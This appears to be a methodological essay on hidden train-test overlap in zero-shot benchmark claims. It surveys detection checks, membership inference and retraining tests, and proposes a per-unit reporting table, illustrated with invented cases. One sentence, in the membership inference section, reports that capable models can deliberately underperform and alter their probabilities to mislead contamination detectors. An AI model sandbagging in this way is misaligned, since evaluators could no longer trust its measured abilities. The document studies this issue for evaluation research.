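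Testing a model on a concept it has never seen requires removing that concept from its training data. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) did this with everyday concepts such as zebras, pizza and umbrellas. It filtered images as well as captions, because an image of a zebra might have a caption about a giraffe. The filtering removed at most 9% of the data, so the experiment is feasible for a few concepts, but the paper warns that less direct forms of leakage may remain.

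The problem persists in more recent models. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on 560 concept phrases in seven categories. Later models did not necessarily recognize more of the concepts, and a model with a better overall score could do worse in some categories.

### Tables from the web

A *tabular language model* reads a row of a table as text and predicts a missing value. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained on about four million tables from Common Crawl and GitHub. Its developers had reported gains of 5 to 15 points over established methods. They acknowledged that up to a third of the benchmark tables might be in the training data, but expected this overlap to have little effect, partly because of CLIP's duplicate analysis.

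Gorla and Puduppully tested the model on 165 of the benchmark's datasets, with four worked examples in each prompt. They then searched the training data for material from the datasets with the highest scores and found three forms of leakage:

- All 753 rows of a dataset on women's employment were in the training data, together with the answers. Some column names differed slightly, such as "k618" instead of "kids618". Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this dataset.
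- Individual test records appeared in several training tables with their answers. Some daily Bitcoin prices, for example, appeared in up to four parts of the training data.
- In one case, the records were absent but the facts needed to answer were present. The task was to name the weekday of a workout on a Peloton exercise bike from data that included its date. A search for one date together with its weekday found 844 matches in unrelated tables.

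The third form resembles concept overlap more than copying. The weekday of a date is ordinary knowledge, and using it is not cheating. But the 99.4% score on that dataset is poor evidence for the disputed claim that the model can reason about tables.

Gorla and Puduppully trained the same base model on 50,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a collection that contains no tables, to find out what else could explain the results. For tasks that ask which quarter of a range a number falls in, they also trained a version, Alpaca+Q, on 10,000 examples in that format. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below the score from always guessing the most common answer.

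| Datasets | Base model | Alpaca | Alpaca+Q | Tabula-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 classification datasets | −9.4 | +1.6 | – | +6.5 |
| 26 quartile datasets | −16.7 | +5.6 | +25.8 | +34.0 |
| 12 of these, on stocks and finance | – | – | +48.2 | +66.1 |
| The other 14 | – | – | +6.7 | +6.5 |

Gorla and Puduppully emphasize that Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy on classification (58.6% against 63.5%). But a baseline that always guesses the most common answer would score about 57%, or 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, so the 92.2% figure makes the two models look closer than they are. Alpaca's gain over that baseline was only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. Tabula-8B's gain, however, came from a minority of datasets. Its median lead over the baseline was 2.5 points on yes-or-no tasks, and on tasks with more categories its median was 0.3 points below the baseline. Eight of the ten datasets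 that contributed most to its lead over Alpaca showed signs of leakage.

On the quartile tasks, Tabula-8B's advantage over Alpaca+Q came entirely from stock and financial data, where copied records were common. However, Alpaca+Q had also been trained on tables, since its 10,000 examples came from 20 other quartile datasets in the same benchmark. A little training on similar tables can therefore match training on four million tables, at least on the 14 datasets outside finance.

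Some of the claimed generalization may be real. After Gorla and Puduppully excluded five classification datasets with known leakage, training on tables still accounted for 27% of Tabula-8B's improvement over the base model. But they searched only for material from the highest-scoring datasets and did not retrain the model without the leaked tables, so undetected overlap could also explain part of the 27%.

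## How to check a zero-shot claim

No single check can confirm that a test is unseen, because each one detects only some kinds of overlap. Any of them can refute a claim, though, so it makes sense to start with the easiest. For example, if the developers' own documents list the benchmark's training split, the dataset was not held out, and nobody needs to search for copied items. The table lists six checks, roughly in order of increasing effort.

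| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace dataset lineage | Shared datasets and source collections, including those inherited through other datasets | Undocumented sources; which items are shared | Anyone, if the developers name their datasets |
| Match source identifiers | The same video, image or record under the same identifier | Renamed copies; other items from the same source | Anyone with both lists of identifiers |
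| Compare label names and definitions | Shared classes, question types and annotation rules | Copied items; the effect on the score | Anyone with the label lists, guidelines and some examples |
| Search for near-duplicates by hash or embedding | Copied, renamed and lightly edited items | Reworded or heavily altered copies; shared styles | Anyone with the training data |
| Retrain without the related dataset | How much that dataset raises the score | Overlap through other datasets or earlier training | Developers, or outsiders with the data, code and computing power |
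| Test on material created after training | Scores that depended on having trained on the test items | Shared classes, formats and older material from the same source | Anyone who can query the model |

### Records and labels

A benchmark can enter a training mixture as part of another dataset. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) maps how datasets for training language models derive from one another. It found that two collections of maths problems, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, had directly incorporated the Omni-MATH benchmark. A third dataset, Caco-1.3M, incorporated both collections and inherited the contamination, at a rate of 37.95%. A developer who trained on Caco-1.3M could truthfully say that Omni-MATH was not on the list of training datasets. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also found Omni-MATH in Big-Math-RL-Verified, and found a version of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench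 in another training set, DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset.

Auditors can trace a dataset's lineage only as far as its documentation allows, but they can sometimes use documented lineage to check a scan for benchmark questions. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a scan of popular training datasets for questions from cybersecurity benchmarks. The scan flagged Primus-Reasoning, whose creators report building it from tasks in the CTIBench benchmark. Finding this known case gives some reason to trust the scan on datasets with poorer records.

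Matching identifiers takes little more work. A YouTube video keeps the same identifier when several datasets reuse it, so a program only has to put the training and test identifiers into the same format and look for matches.

Comparing labels takes more judgement. An auditor can start with the class names, but Gowda and colleagues also had to compare the videos when they made TruZe. The auditor should also read the annotation guidelines and question templates, because a list of class names won't show whether two datasets share a rule about where an event begins.

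### Searching for copies

Most searches of text look for shared *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open language models, converted the 8-grams of 208 benchmarks into hashes (short codes that are quick to look up) and scanned all their training data for matches. They removed the matching documents for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), matching documents made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data. The developers acknowledge that the scan cannot find paraphrased or translated benchmark items.

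Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for *semantic duplicates*, training items that teach a model to solve a test item without sharing its wording. They turned 260 GB of text into embeddings, found the closest matches to each test item, and had a language model judge some of the pairs. Embedding alone took eight high-end processors about two days, although it covered only 1% of the pretraining data.

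They found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. Their definition of a semantic duplicate is broad, since it includes training items that pose a more general version of the test problem. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which many programmers have done independently, so many of these matches are closer to concept overlap than to copying.

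The search also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets, even though the developers had run a standard filter. They have since corrected the error.

A low contamination rate can mislead. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that only about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates, yet most CodeForces problems have at least one. The share of test items with a match in the training data is therefore more informative than the share of training documents that match a test item. For images and video, the threshold for counting a match matters just as much. The one Ramos and colleagues used missed most altered copies.

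Giving each test example the label of its most similar training example can indicate whether the matches reveal any answers. *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors* (Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi, 2023) reports that this baseline was right 78.9% of the time on SST-2, a benchmark of positive and negative film reviews, compared with 48.9% for random guessing and 96.8% for a fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, it was right 51.8% of the time, barely better than the 49.6% for guessing. These results come from training and test splits of the same dataset, but an auditor could run the baseline across datasets.

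### Three audits from 2026

Three recent studies of video models include an overlap audit, and all three report no matches. In April 2026, *From Plausible to Grounded* (Quan, Shi and colleagues) compared file names. In July, Zhu and colleagues compared YouTube identifiers for TimeLens2. In November, *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang) compared text. The table shows which kinds of overlap each audit covered.

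| Kind of overlap | Quan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item, same name or wording | yes | YouTube videos only | text only |
| Renamed or edited copy | no | no | lightly edited text only |
| Other items from the same source collection | no | no | no |
| Shared classes or topics | no | no | partly |
| Annotation style and question format | no | no | no |
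| Earlier training of the underlying model | no | no | no |

To make the identifiers comparable, Zhu and colleagues removed the prefix that ActivityNet adds to each one and shortened the clip names in QVHighlights to the 11-character YouTube identifier. They then compared the training list with seven test sets and found no identifiers in common.

The comparison could not have found any overlap for two of the seven test sets, Charades and Ego4D, because neither uses YouTube identifiers. Those two supply 7,915 of the 16,196 test queries, or 49%. Most videos in a third test set, MomentSeeker, have new names with no record of their origin. Zhu and colleagues state these limits and conclude only that no recoverable identifier overlaps, which is all the method can support. They also trained on Ego4D's official training split, so the score on its validation split is in-domain regardless of the audit.

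Quan and colleagues trained existing models further on 1,891 captioned videos from six collections, including ActivityNet and Charades. They standardized the file names and compared them with those of 8,193 test videos in six benchmarks. None matched, nor did any in a larger training set of 2,757 videos. They concluded that direct reuse of test clips cannot explain their model's gains. This conclusion is too strong because anyone who assembles a benchmark can rename the files, which makes file names less reliable than YouTube identifiers for matching videos. They also did not check whether the benchmarks contain other videos from the six collections.

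The audit also leaves out one of the paper's own tests, a separate set of 200 examples for checking whether a correct claim about a video rests on correct details. The 8-billion-parameter model gained between 11.2 and 18.7 points on this test, compared with 0.7 to 6.6 points on the six benchmarks. The training method was designed to improve this kind of consistency, so the larger gains are not by themselves evidence of overlap. But the examples derive from AGQA-Decomp, a version of AGQA, and AGQA's videos come from Charades. A shared source is easiest to establish for this test, yet nobody checked it for shared videos.

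Zhao and colleagues tested whether language models could use notes compiled from 48 tutorial videos to answer questions about chess openings. The 110 test questions came from 24 other videos. They compared each test question with 174 training questions and 2,564 passages from the training videos' subtitles. No pair reached 0.8 on any of the four similarity measures they used.

For the subtitles, the 0.8 threshold is too high for at least one of the measures, Jaccard similarity. This is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. If a question has 40 distinct words and a subtitle passage has 120, the similarity cannot exceed 40/120, or 0.33, even if the passage contains every word of the question. Finding no matches at 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the subtitles don't contain the questions. The comparison with training questions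 is more convincing because they are closer in length.

The audit did not compare the test questions with the notes the models read during the test, or examine the video frames. The training and test videos cover the same 12 openings, so a test frame could show a board position from a training video even if the wording is different. That would be acceptable if the claim is that the model can learn an opening from one video and answer questions about another, but not if the claim is about unfamiliar positions.

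The study's own comparison partly addresses one gap in the audit, the model's possible earlier exposure to the test videos. Gemini 3 Flash answered 48.2% of the test questions correctly without the notes and 71.8% with them. Earlier exposure would have helped in both conditions, so it is unlikely to explain the gain.

### The retraining test

Finding overlap does not show how much it affected the score. To measure the effect, researchers can train two versions of the model and compare their test scores. One version is trained with the suspect dataset, and the other replaces it with an equal amount of unrelated data of the same kind, with labels of similar quality.

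Suppose a model's training data includes 10,000 captioned videos from the same collection as a benchmark. Researchers can train a second model with 10,000 captioned videos from elsewhere in their place, then test both models on the benchmark and on an unrelated test of the same skill.

| | Related test | Unrelated test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the suspect dataset | 62 | 54 |
| Trained with unrelated data in its place | 55 | 52 |
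| Change | +7 | +2 |

The suspect dataset raised the related score by 7 points, but some of that may come from its simply being good training data. If so, it should help on other tests too, and the 2-point gain on the unrelated test estimates this general benefit. What remains is specific to the related test:

overlap effect = (62 − 55) − (54 − 52) = 5 points.

The subtraction assumes that better general ability would raise both scores by the same amount. That assumption can fail if one test is much harder or if one score is already close to the maximum, so several unrelated tests are better than one. Scores can also vary by chance between training runs. If each of the four scores has a standard deviation of 1 point and they vary independently, the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 points. An effect of 5 points would then be fairly convincing, but an effect of 2 would not. Averaging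 four runs of each model would halve the estimate's standard deviation.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design with MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half the items, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When they trained instead on the non-duplicate texts in Olmo's data most similar to MuSR items, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy also stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. The TrueDetective control is weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard for the model to show any general improvement.

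Comparing seen with unseen items from the same benchmark can understate the effect of overlap. Where both halves gained equally, this comparison would have put the effect near zero, because the model had learned something that helped with the whole benchmark. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half, so the comparison would have found only 5 of the 11.5 points. An unrelated test is needed to find the rest.

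Even a small amount of overlap may raise a model's test score. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed artificial duplicates of MuSR items into training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on items without duplicates. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so the experiment doesn't show whether duplicates affected Olmo 3's published score.

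Published ablations sometimes provide a rough version of the test. Zhu and colleagues report results for a 4-billion-parameter model before and after they added Ego4D's training split to its training mixture. Its mIoU rose by 0.5 points on Ego4D and by an average of 0.3 on the other six tests, which leaves about 0.2 points specific to Ego4D. Even training on the benchmark's own split seems to have made little difference. But they only added data and removed none, and the model they started from may already have been trained on Ego4D.

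### Material created after training

Outsiders can rarely retrain a large commercial model, but they can test it on new data. *FiMMIA* (2025), a paper on detecting training data, notes that concern about contamination has led researchers to adopt regularly updated benchmarks. TS-Arena goes further by collecting forecasts before the actual values exist.

The test material must be newly recorded, since a video uploaded last month may contain ten-year-old footage. The auditor also needs to know when the last stage of training ended, and for a closed model usually has to rely on the developer for that date. New videos can still show classes that appeared in the training data, and annotators can still label them under the same rules, so a good score supports a claim about unseen items but not about unseen tasks.

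### Membership inference

When developers keep their training data secret, researchers can try *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given item. A method computes a score for the item and classifies it as training data if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Many methods base the score on how well the model predicts the text, because text from the training data tends to be easier to predict. Repetitive text is easy for any model to predict, so Zlib, one of the simplest methods, adjusts for this by also measuring how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

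*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. The study used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and matched training and non-training texts for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. It scored each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-training text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods averaged 0.68. Zlib, one of the best, reached 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, which include easily detected maths problems, but only 0.59 on pretraining data, which include most of the web text.

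Higher published figures may reflect differences between the training texts and the other texts, rather than a method's ability to detect training data. In some earlier tests, the training texts dated from before 2017 and the others from after 2023, so a method could succeed by recognizing the period. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to "blind" methods that outperform published methods on such tests without consulting the model. Shi and colleagues found that a mismatch between the two groups of texts could shift the AUC by as much as 0.42.

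Most of these methods also need the probability that a model assigns to each token, which many companies do not provide. *FiMMIA* adds that capable models can deliberately underperform in tests, and a model that altered its probabilities would mislead these methods.

Other methods use only the text a model produces. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, trained models on 300 benchmark questions and tested whether several methods could distinguish those questions from 300 others. The most consistent method had the model write out the answer options and compared them with the originals. It achieved F1 scores of 82% to 100%, but the models had been trained on the leaked questions ten times, far more often than a web page might be repeated in training data. The method also wrongly flagged questions as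 leaked when many of them used the same options, such as "True" and "False", because a model can reproduce those without having seen the question.

A clean result is weak evidence even if the method works as well as the best in *OLMo-Detect*. Suppose that the scores of training and non-training texts follow bell curves of equal width and that the AUC is 0.68. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of non-training texts, the method catches about 27% of training texts. An auditor who thinks an item is 50% likely to have been in training, and then gets a clean result, should lower that estimate only to

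(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 45%.

*Dataset inference* tests many items together so that weak signals can add up. According to *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the statistical version of this approach requires some items known to be in the training data and others known not to be, which auditors of closed models often lack. Spiesberger and colleagues expect tests of memorization to miss semantic duplicates. Even a perfect membership test would not check for shared sources, classes or annotation styles.

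### Lower scores on "clean" subsets

Auditors often remove overlapping items and recalculate the score. A lower score does not prove that overlap had inflated the original, because the removed items may have been easier. In *Our Own Jev*, the overlapping sessions were easier even for a model that had not trained on them. Similarly, Spiesberger and colleagues found that CodeForces problems with lower difficulty ratings were more likely to have semantic duplicates.

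The rule for removing items can also lower a score by itself. Hidayat and colleagues flagged MMLU questions whose options a model could reproduce. In one version of the analysis, they removed a question if any model had both triggered the flag and answered it correctly. This removed 6,547 of the 14,042 questions, and scores fell.

Part of that fall would occur even if the detector flagged questions at random. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the detector flags 20 questions, including 14 that the model answered correctly. Removing only those 14 leaves 56 correct answers out of 86, and the score drops from 70% to 65%. Removing all 20 leaves 56 out of 80, which is still 70%. Hidayat and colleagues' rule covered several models at once, so the effect on any one of them would be less direct, but it still favoured removing questions that some model could answer. When they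 removed every flagged question, whether or not models had answered it correctly, some models' scores rose, and GPT-4o moved ahead of Gemini-2.0-Flash into first place.

A stable score is not proof of innocence either. If the remaining items happen to be easier, that can hide a real loss.

A reference model that did not train on the overlapping items can help separate the effect of overlap from the effect of harder items. If the suspect model falls from 70% to 61% on the clean subset and the reference model falls from 60% to 54%, then 6 of the 9 points probably reflect harder items, and about 3 may reflect overlap. Where items have difficulty ratings, as in CodeForces, auditors can also compare overlapping and clean items of similar difficulty. For a closed model, an older model can serve as the reference if its training ended before anyone wrote the benchmark's questions, although it may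 still have trained on the videos or texts the questions are based on.

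## A definition and a reporting standard

Each way of checking for overlap finds some kinds and misses others. Developers who check for overlap therefore need to report which kinds they found to be absent, and the word "zero-shot" alone does not convey that.

### Why a claim must name the held-out unit

The argument has four premises:

1. People use zero-shot scores to predict how a model will do on new material.
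2. The prediction is reliable only if the test is about as far from the training data as the new material will be.
3. Each kind of overlap brings the test closer to the training data in some respect.
4. What is new about the new material varies from one user to another.

If these premises are true, readers can judge the prediction only if they know what was new about the test. Anyone who makes a zero-shot claim must therefore state what the developers held out.

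The first premise describes the usual purpose of such scores. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to consider whether results will carry over to real conditions. It also warns that systems trained on a benchmark's "contents or formats" may score higher than they would on unseen data. Some researchers only want to compare two training methods on a fixed task. They don't need the prediction, but they must know that both models had the same exposure to the test.

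*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second premise. OpenAI had reported strong results for GPT-4 on Codeforces programming problems, but outside testers then found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but anyone who had used the original score to predict success on new problems would have been badly wrong. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly argue that reworded copies of test items bias a benchmark's estimate of how well a model generalizes.

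"Distance" here has several dimensions. For each kind of unit U, let h_U(E) be 1 if the training mixture and the test E share no unit of that kind, and 0 if they share any. Define h_U(N) in the same way for the new material N. The test matches the new material if

h_U(E) = h_U(N) for every U that affects the score.

A match is necessary for a good prediction but not sufficient, because the new material may be harder. The formula also counts one shared video the same as a thousand.

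Suppose a cookery school wants to use a model to search its own recordings. The videos and their source will be new to the model, but it will have seen activities such as chopping and stirring in training. The most useful test for the school would use new videos from a new source, showing familiar activities. If the activities were also all new, the test would probably underestimate the model's performance on the school's recordings. Overlap between the test and the training data is a problem when the user's material lacks it.

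The third premise allows for cases where overlap doesn't raise the score. Chronos did no better on rain gauges it had trained on, and relabelled copies of ImageNet pictures lowered a classifier's accuracy. Readers can learn about exposure from the named unit, but they need other evidence to estimate its effect on the score.

Some researchers already report results in a way that suits the fourth premise. *RoboGround* (2025), a paper on robots that pick up and place objects, reports separate zero-shot results for unseen objects and unseen classes. The researchers withheld 30 classes of object entirely and a quarter of the objects in each remaining class. A warehouse operator expecting new kinds of mug can use the result for unseen objects, and one expecting things unlike anything in training can use the result for unseen classes. In medicine, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal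 Benchmarks* (2026) recommends keeping all tissue from one collection site in either the training set or the test set, so that the score estimates how a model will do at a new site. It criticizes the current practice of publishing a single zero-shot accuracy without disclosing what the model has seen.

The form introduced at the start, "zero-shot with respect to U", needs two additions. The training mixture must include the data used to train any model the developers started from, and the developers must explain how they know that the unit is absent from the mixture.

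### Three objections

**Zero-shot should mean only that nobody fitted the model to the target.** Chen and Wang use the term this way in forecasting, and it is useful to people who have no labelled data and want to know whether a model works as it is. But this definition depends on when training happened. Developers who train on a benchmark's training split in a final stage have fine-tuned the model, but if they mix the same examples into an earlier stage and stop there, the score counts as zero-shot even though the model has learned from them.

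This problem also arises in research on graphs, which are networks of linked records. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) reports that existing "zero-shot" tests on a graph's nodes use labelled data from the pretraining graph, which "essentially violates the definition". The researchers ran a different analysis for those tasks. A phrase such as "without adaptation" would keep the useful meaning and reserve "zero-shot" for claims about training data.

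**No test is wholly unrelated to web data.** This rules out any absolute meaning of "unseen", but not a claim about a named unit. A model that has seen thousands of kitchens may still have seen none of the videos in a kitchen test. Zhang and colleagues accept that overlap is not always bad, which is partly why they avoid the word "contamination". Still, developers of models trained on web data will rarely be able to claim that everyday classes were absent from the training data.

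**A ban on all related data would rule out most tests**, because almost every forecasting dataset that Meyer and colleagues traced had appeared in some model's training data. If papers name the held-out unit instead, those tests remain usable. But the models can't be put in a simple ranking, because two models with different exposure to a test are not directly comparable. On a long leaderboard, only a few models might have the same exposure.

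Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that benchmark makers should release data in a form that researchers can use for testing but models can't learn from. If that worked, copied test items would no longer matter, but a model could still learn the benchmark's classes and annotation style from other datasets.

### Three definitions and four cases

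"Zero-shot" could be defined in three main ways. A strict ban allows the label only if the training data contain nothing related to the test. A dataset-name rule allows it if the benchmark's name is not on the list of training datasets. The third option replaces the single label with a statement, for each held-out unit, of what was absent from the training data and what was present.

Consider four invented cases, each involving a benchmark called KitchenBench with 1,000 test videos:

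1. *Relabelled videos.* The developers trained on a dataset called DinnerClips. Its makers had taken 300 of the test videos and written new captions for them.
2. *New kitchens.* The developers trained on web videos of people chopping and stirring. The test videos show the same activities, but the benchmark's makers filmed them in kitchens that no earlier dataset includes.
3. *New edition.* The developers trained on the first edition of KitchenBench. They test on the second, for which a different team filmed other kitchens and wrote new annotation rules.
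4. *Closed model.* The developers publish nothing about their training data.

In the table, a verdict is right if it correctly indicates whether the score is a fair guide to performance on the cookery school's own recordings.

| Case | Strict ban | Dataset-name rule | Statement for each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled videos | not zero-shot (right) | zero-shot (wrong) | 300 items present, so source and dataset also present |
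| New kitchens | not zero-shot (wrong) | zero-shot (right) | classes present; items, source and dataset absent |
| New edition | not zero-shot (wrong) | not zero-shot (wrong) | classes and dataset present; items, source and annotation style absent |
| Closed model | no verdict possible | zero-shot, if silence counts as absence (unsupported) | everything unknown |

The strict ban rejects good tests. The dataset-name rule also rejects good tests when makers collect new videos under an old name, and it accepts bad ones when makers reuse videos under a new name.

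No yes-or-no rule would suit every reader, because readers need the model for different things. Suppose a chocolate maker wants to find rare techniques that no training dataset covers. The test in the new kitchens is a poor guide for this reader, because the model had already trained on every activity in it. For this reader, the ban classifies that test correctly and the dataset-name rule does not. The entries in the last column are the same for both readers, and each can compare them with their own material.

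The statement for each unit also has weaknesses. It takes longer to read than a single word, and its entries can be false. If the developers in the first case had compared only file names, and the DinnerClips team had renamed the files, the statement would list the test videos as absent. The statement also doesn't show how much the overlap affects the score. If the model is 10 points more accurate on the 300 copied videos than on the rest, the copies add 3 points to the overall score, but a reader needs separate results for the two groups to know that.

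### What existing standards require

Zhang and colleagues ask developers to either release their training data or publish how much of the test set appears in it whenever they report results on a public test set. Developers can choose how to measure this overlap but must describe their method clearly. Zhang and colleagues compare this to statistics, where authors normally publish confidence intervals with their results.

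Zhang and colleagues examined the main language model from each of 30 developers and found that nine met this standard. Four developers had released their training data, and the other five had published overlap figures and a method. The standard was lenient, since Zhang and colleagues did not judge how good the methods were. They also credited Apple for filtering out test data beforehand, treating this as an implicit overlap of zero. Such filters often miss reworded copies, so the true overlap may be higher.

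Their main definition covers only test data that appear in the training data. They suggest it could extend to whole tasks or domains, and note that "the training set" is unclear when a model is trained in several stages. They had first tried to get all developers to use the same benchmarks, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers had little incentive to take part.

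*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, sets a stricter criterion. To earn the point for overlap, a company must report it for every capability test whose results it publishes, along with the general method. None of the 13 companies did so, including IBM, which earned 95 of the 100 points. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied the same criterion to the pretraining data of 41 language model releases, and none met it.

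The two studies used different criteria, so the contrast between nine of 30 and none of 41 does not show that disclosure got worse. Llama 3.1 and the first OLMo are in both studies. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 credit for a published analysis and OLMo credit for open training data. The index gives no credit for an analysis of selected benchmarks, or for open data if the developers have not measured the overlap themselves. Under this all-or-nothing rule, a developer who has checked nine benchmarks out of ten gets no more credit than one who has checked none. Attaching the overlap information to each score avoids this problem.

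Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose a form that does attach to each score. It has entries for five routes by which answers can reach a model:

- the test items themselves
- the documents from which someone wrote the items
- later events that revealed the answers
- familiar patterns in the questions
- material the model finds during the test

For each route, the person reporting the score enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Two outside coders helped examine 38 published documents, none of which addressed all five routes. Only 5% fully described a control for copied items.

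This form is the closest precedent for the table proposed below, but it was not designed for the overlaps common in video research. It leaves out contamination that involves several media. Shared classes, annotation styles and task formats would probably all be classed as "familiar patterns", although they need different checks and matter to different readers.

Broader reporting frameworks also mention overlap. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework drawn from 52 papers, whose groups of items include "splits & holdouts" and contamination. It also reports a review of public records for 635 benchmarks, in which the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields checked.

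Official guidance is mostly voluntary or general. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published a draft for comment on choosing automated benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary. According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that results carry over to real conditions. A list of held-out units would be useful evidence for that. California has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training datasets since January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. These summaries could help auditors trace a dataset's lineage, but someone still has to compare them with each test.

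### A proposed table for each score

Under the new standard proposed here, developers who call a score zero-shot would publish a table with seven rows, one for each kind of held-out unit.

| Held-out unit | "Absent" means | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The training data contain no test item and no copy of one | Match identifiers and search for near-copies |
| Source | No training data come from the collection behind the test | Trace the lineage of every training dataset |
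| Class | No training labels cover a class in the test | Compare label lists, definitions and examples |
| Annotation style | No training labels follow the test's annotation rules | Compare guidelines, or rescore against labels made under other rules |
| Task format | No training examples have the test's form of question and answer | Compare question and answer templates |
| Dataset | The training data contain no part or edition of the benchmark, under any name | Trace lineage |
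| Time | The training data end before the test period begins | Compare recording dates with the end of training |

Each row takes one of four entries:

- **Absent, checked.** The developers looked for the unit and did not find it. They name the method and the part of the test it covered. If a check of video identifiers could reach only half of the test, as happened with TimeLens2, the entry applies to that half and the rest is unknown.
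- **Absent, unchecked.** The developers have a specific reason to think the unit is absent, such as a rule they used to choose datasets, but nobody searched for exceptions.
- **Present.** The developers add how much is present, for example the number of test items or classes.
- **Unknown.** The developers give a reason. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three: nobody could verify the answer, nobody looked, or someone knows but will not disclose it.

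The table needs one column for the model the developers started from, one for all the training they did themselves, and one for any model that generated or filtered their training data. A model that generated or filtered data can pass on what it learned from a benchmark, as when a captioning model trained on a benchmark's labels describes new videos in the same style. It will probably pass on habits more easily than answers to particular test items, since it may never describe the test videos. The transparency index already includes questions about companies' main sources of synthetic data and the models from which they derived their own.

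If one column covers several stages with different entries, the developers use the most cautious entry. From most to least cautious, the entries are "present", "unknown", "absent, unchecked" and "absent, checked". The developers can call a score zero-shot with respect to a unit, without qualification, only if every column is marked "absent" for that unit.

Two facts belong beside the table because they concern the test rather than the training. They are the number of worked examples in the prompt and whether the model could search the web or other files during the test, where it might find the answers.

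Now take an invented video model called Kestrel. Its developers report a zero-shot score on HomeMoments, a benchmark that asks when an event happens. Its 500 test videos come from HomeFilm, a collection that volunteers filmed in their own homes in 2023. The developers built Kestrel in three steps:

1. They started from an existing vision-language model. Its makers give 2024 as the end of its training data but do not list the datasets.
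2. They trained it on a million web clips from 2025, with captions by a commercial model whose training data also run to 2024.
3. They fine-tuned it on 80,000 timed descriptions of events from four public datasets. One of these, HouseTasks, uses 3,000 other videos from HomeFilm.

| Held-out unit | Starting model | Developers' own training | Caption model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | unknown | absent, checked | unknown |
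| Source | unknown | present | unknown |
| Class | unknown | present | unknown |
| Annotation style | unknown | absent, unchecked | unknown |
| Task format | unknown | present | unknown |
| Dataset | unknown | absent, checked | unknown |
| Time | present | present | present |

These notes explain the middle column. The developers matched video identifiers for all 500 test videos and searched for similar frames. The source entry refers to the 3,000 HouseTasks videos. The training data has labels for 31 of the test's 40 activities. The entry for annotation style is "unchecked" because a different team annotated HouseTasks and nobody compared the two sets of guidelines. The training answers give start and end times in seconds, as the test requires. The developers traced all four datasets and the web clips and found no part of HomeMoments in them.

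Kestrel's developers can't call it zero-shot without qualification in any row. They could accurately say, "In our own training, Kestrel was zero-shot with respect to the videos and dataset of HomeMoments, but not its source, most of its classes or its task format. We do not know what the starting model and the caption model were trained on." The cookery school needs a test on footage from a new source, and this statement would show it that the score doesn't come from one.

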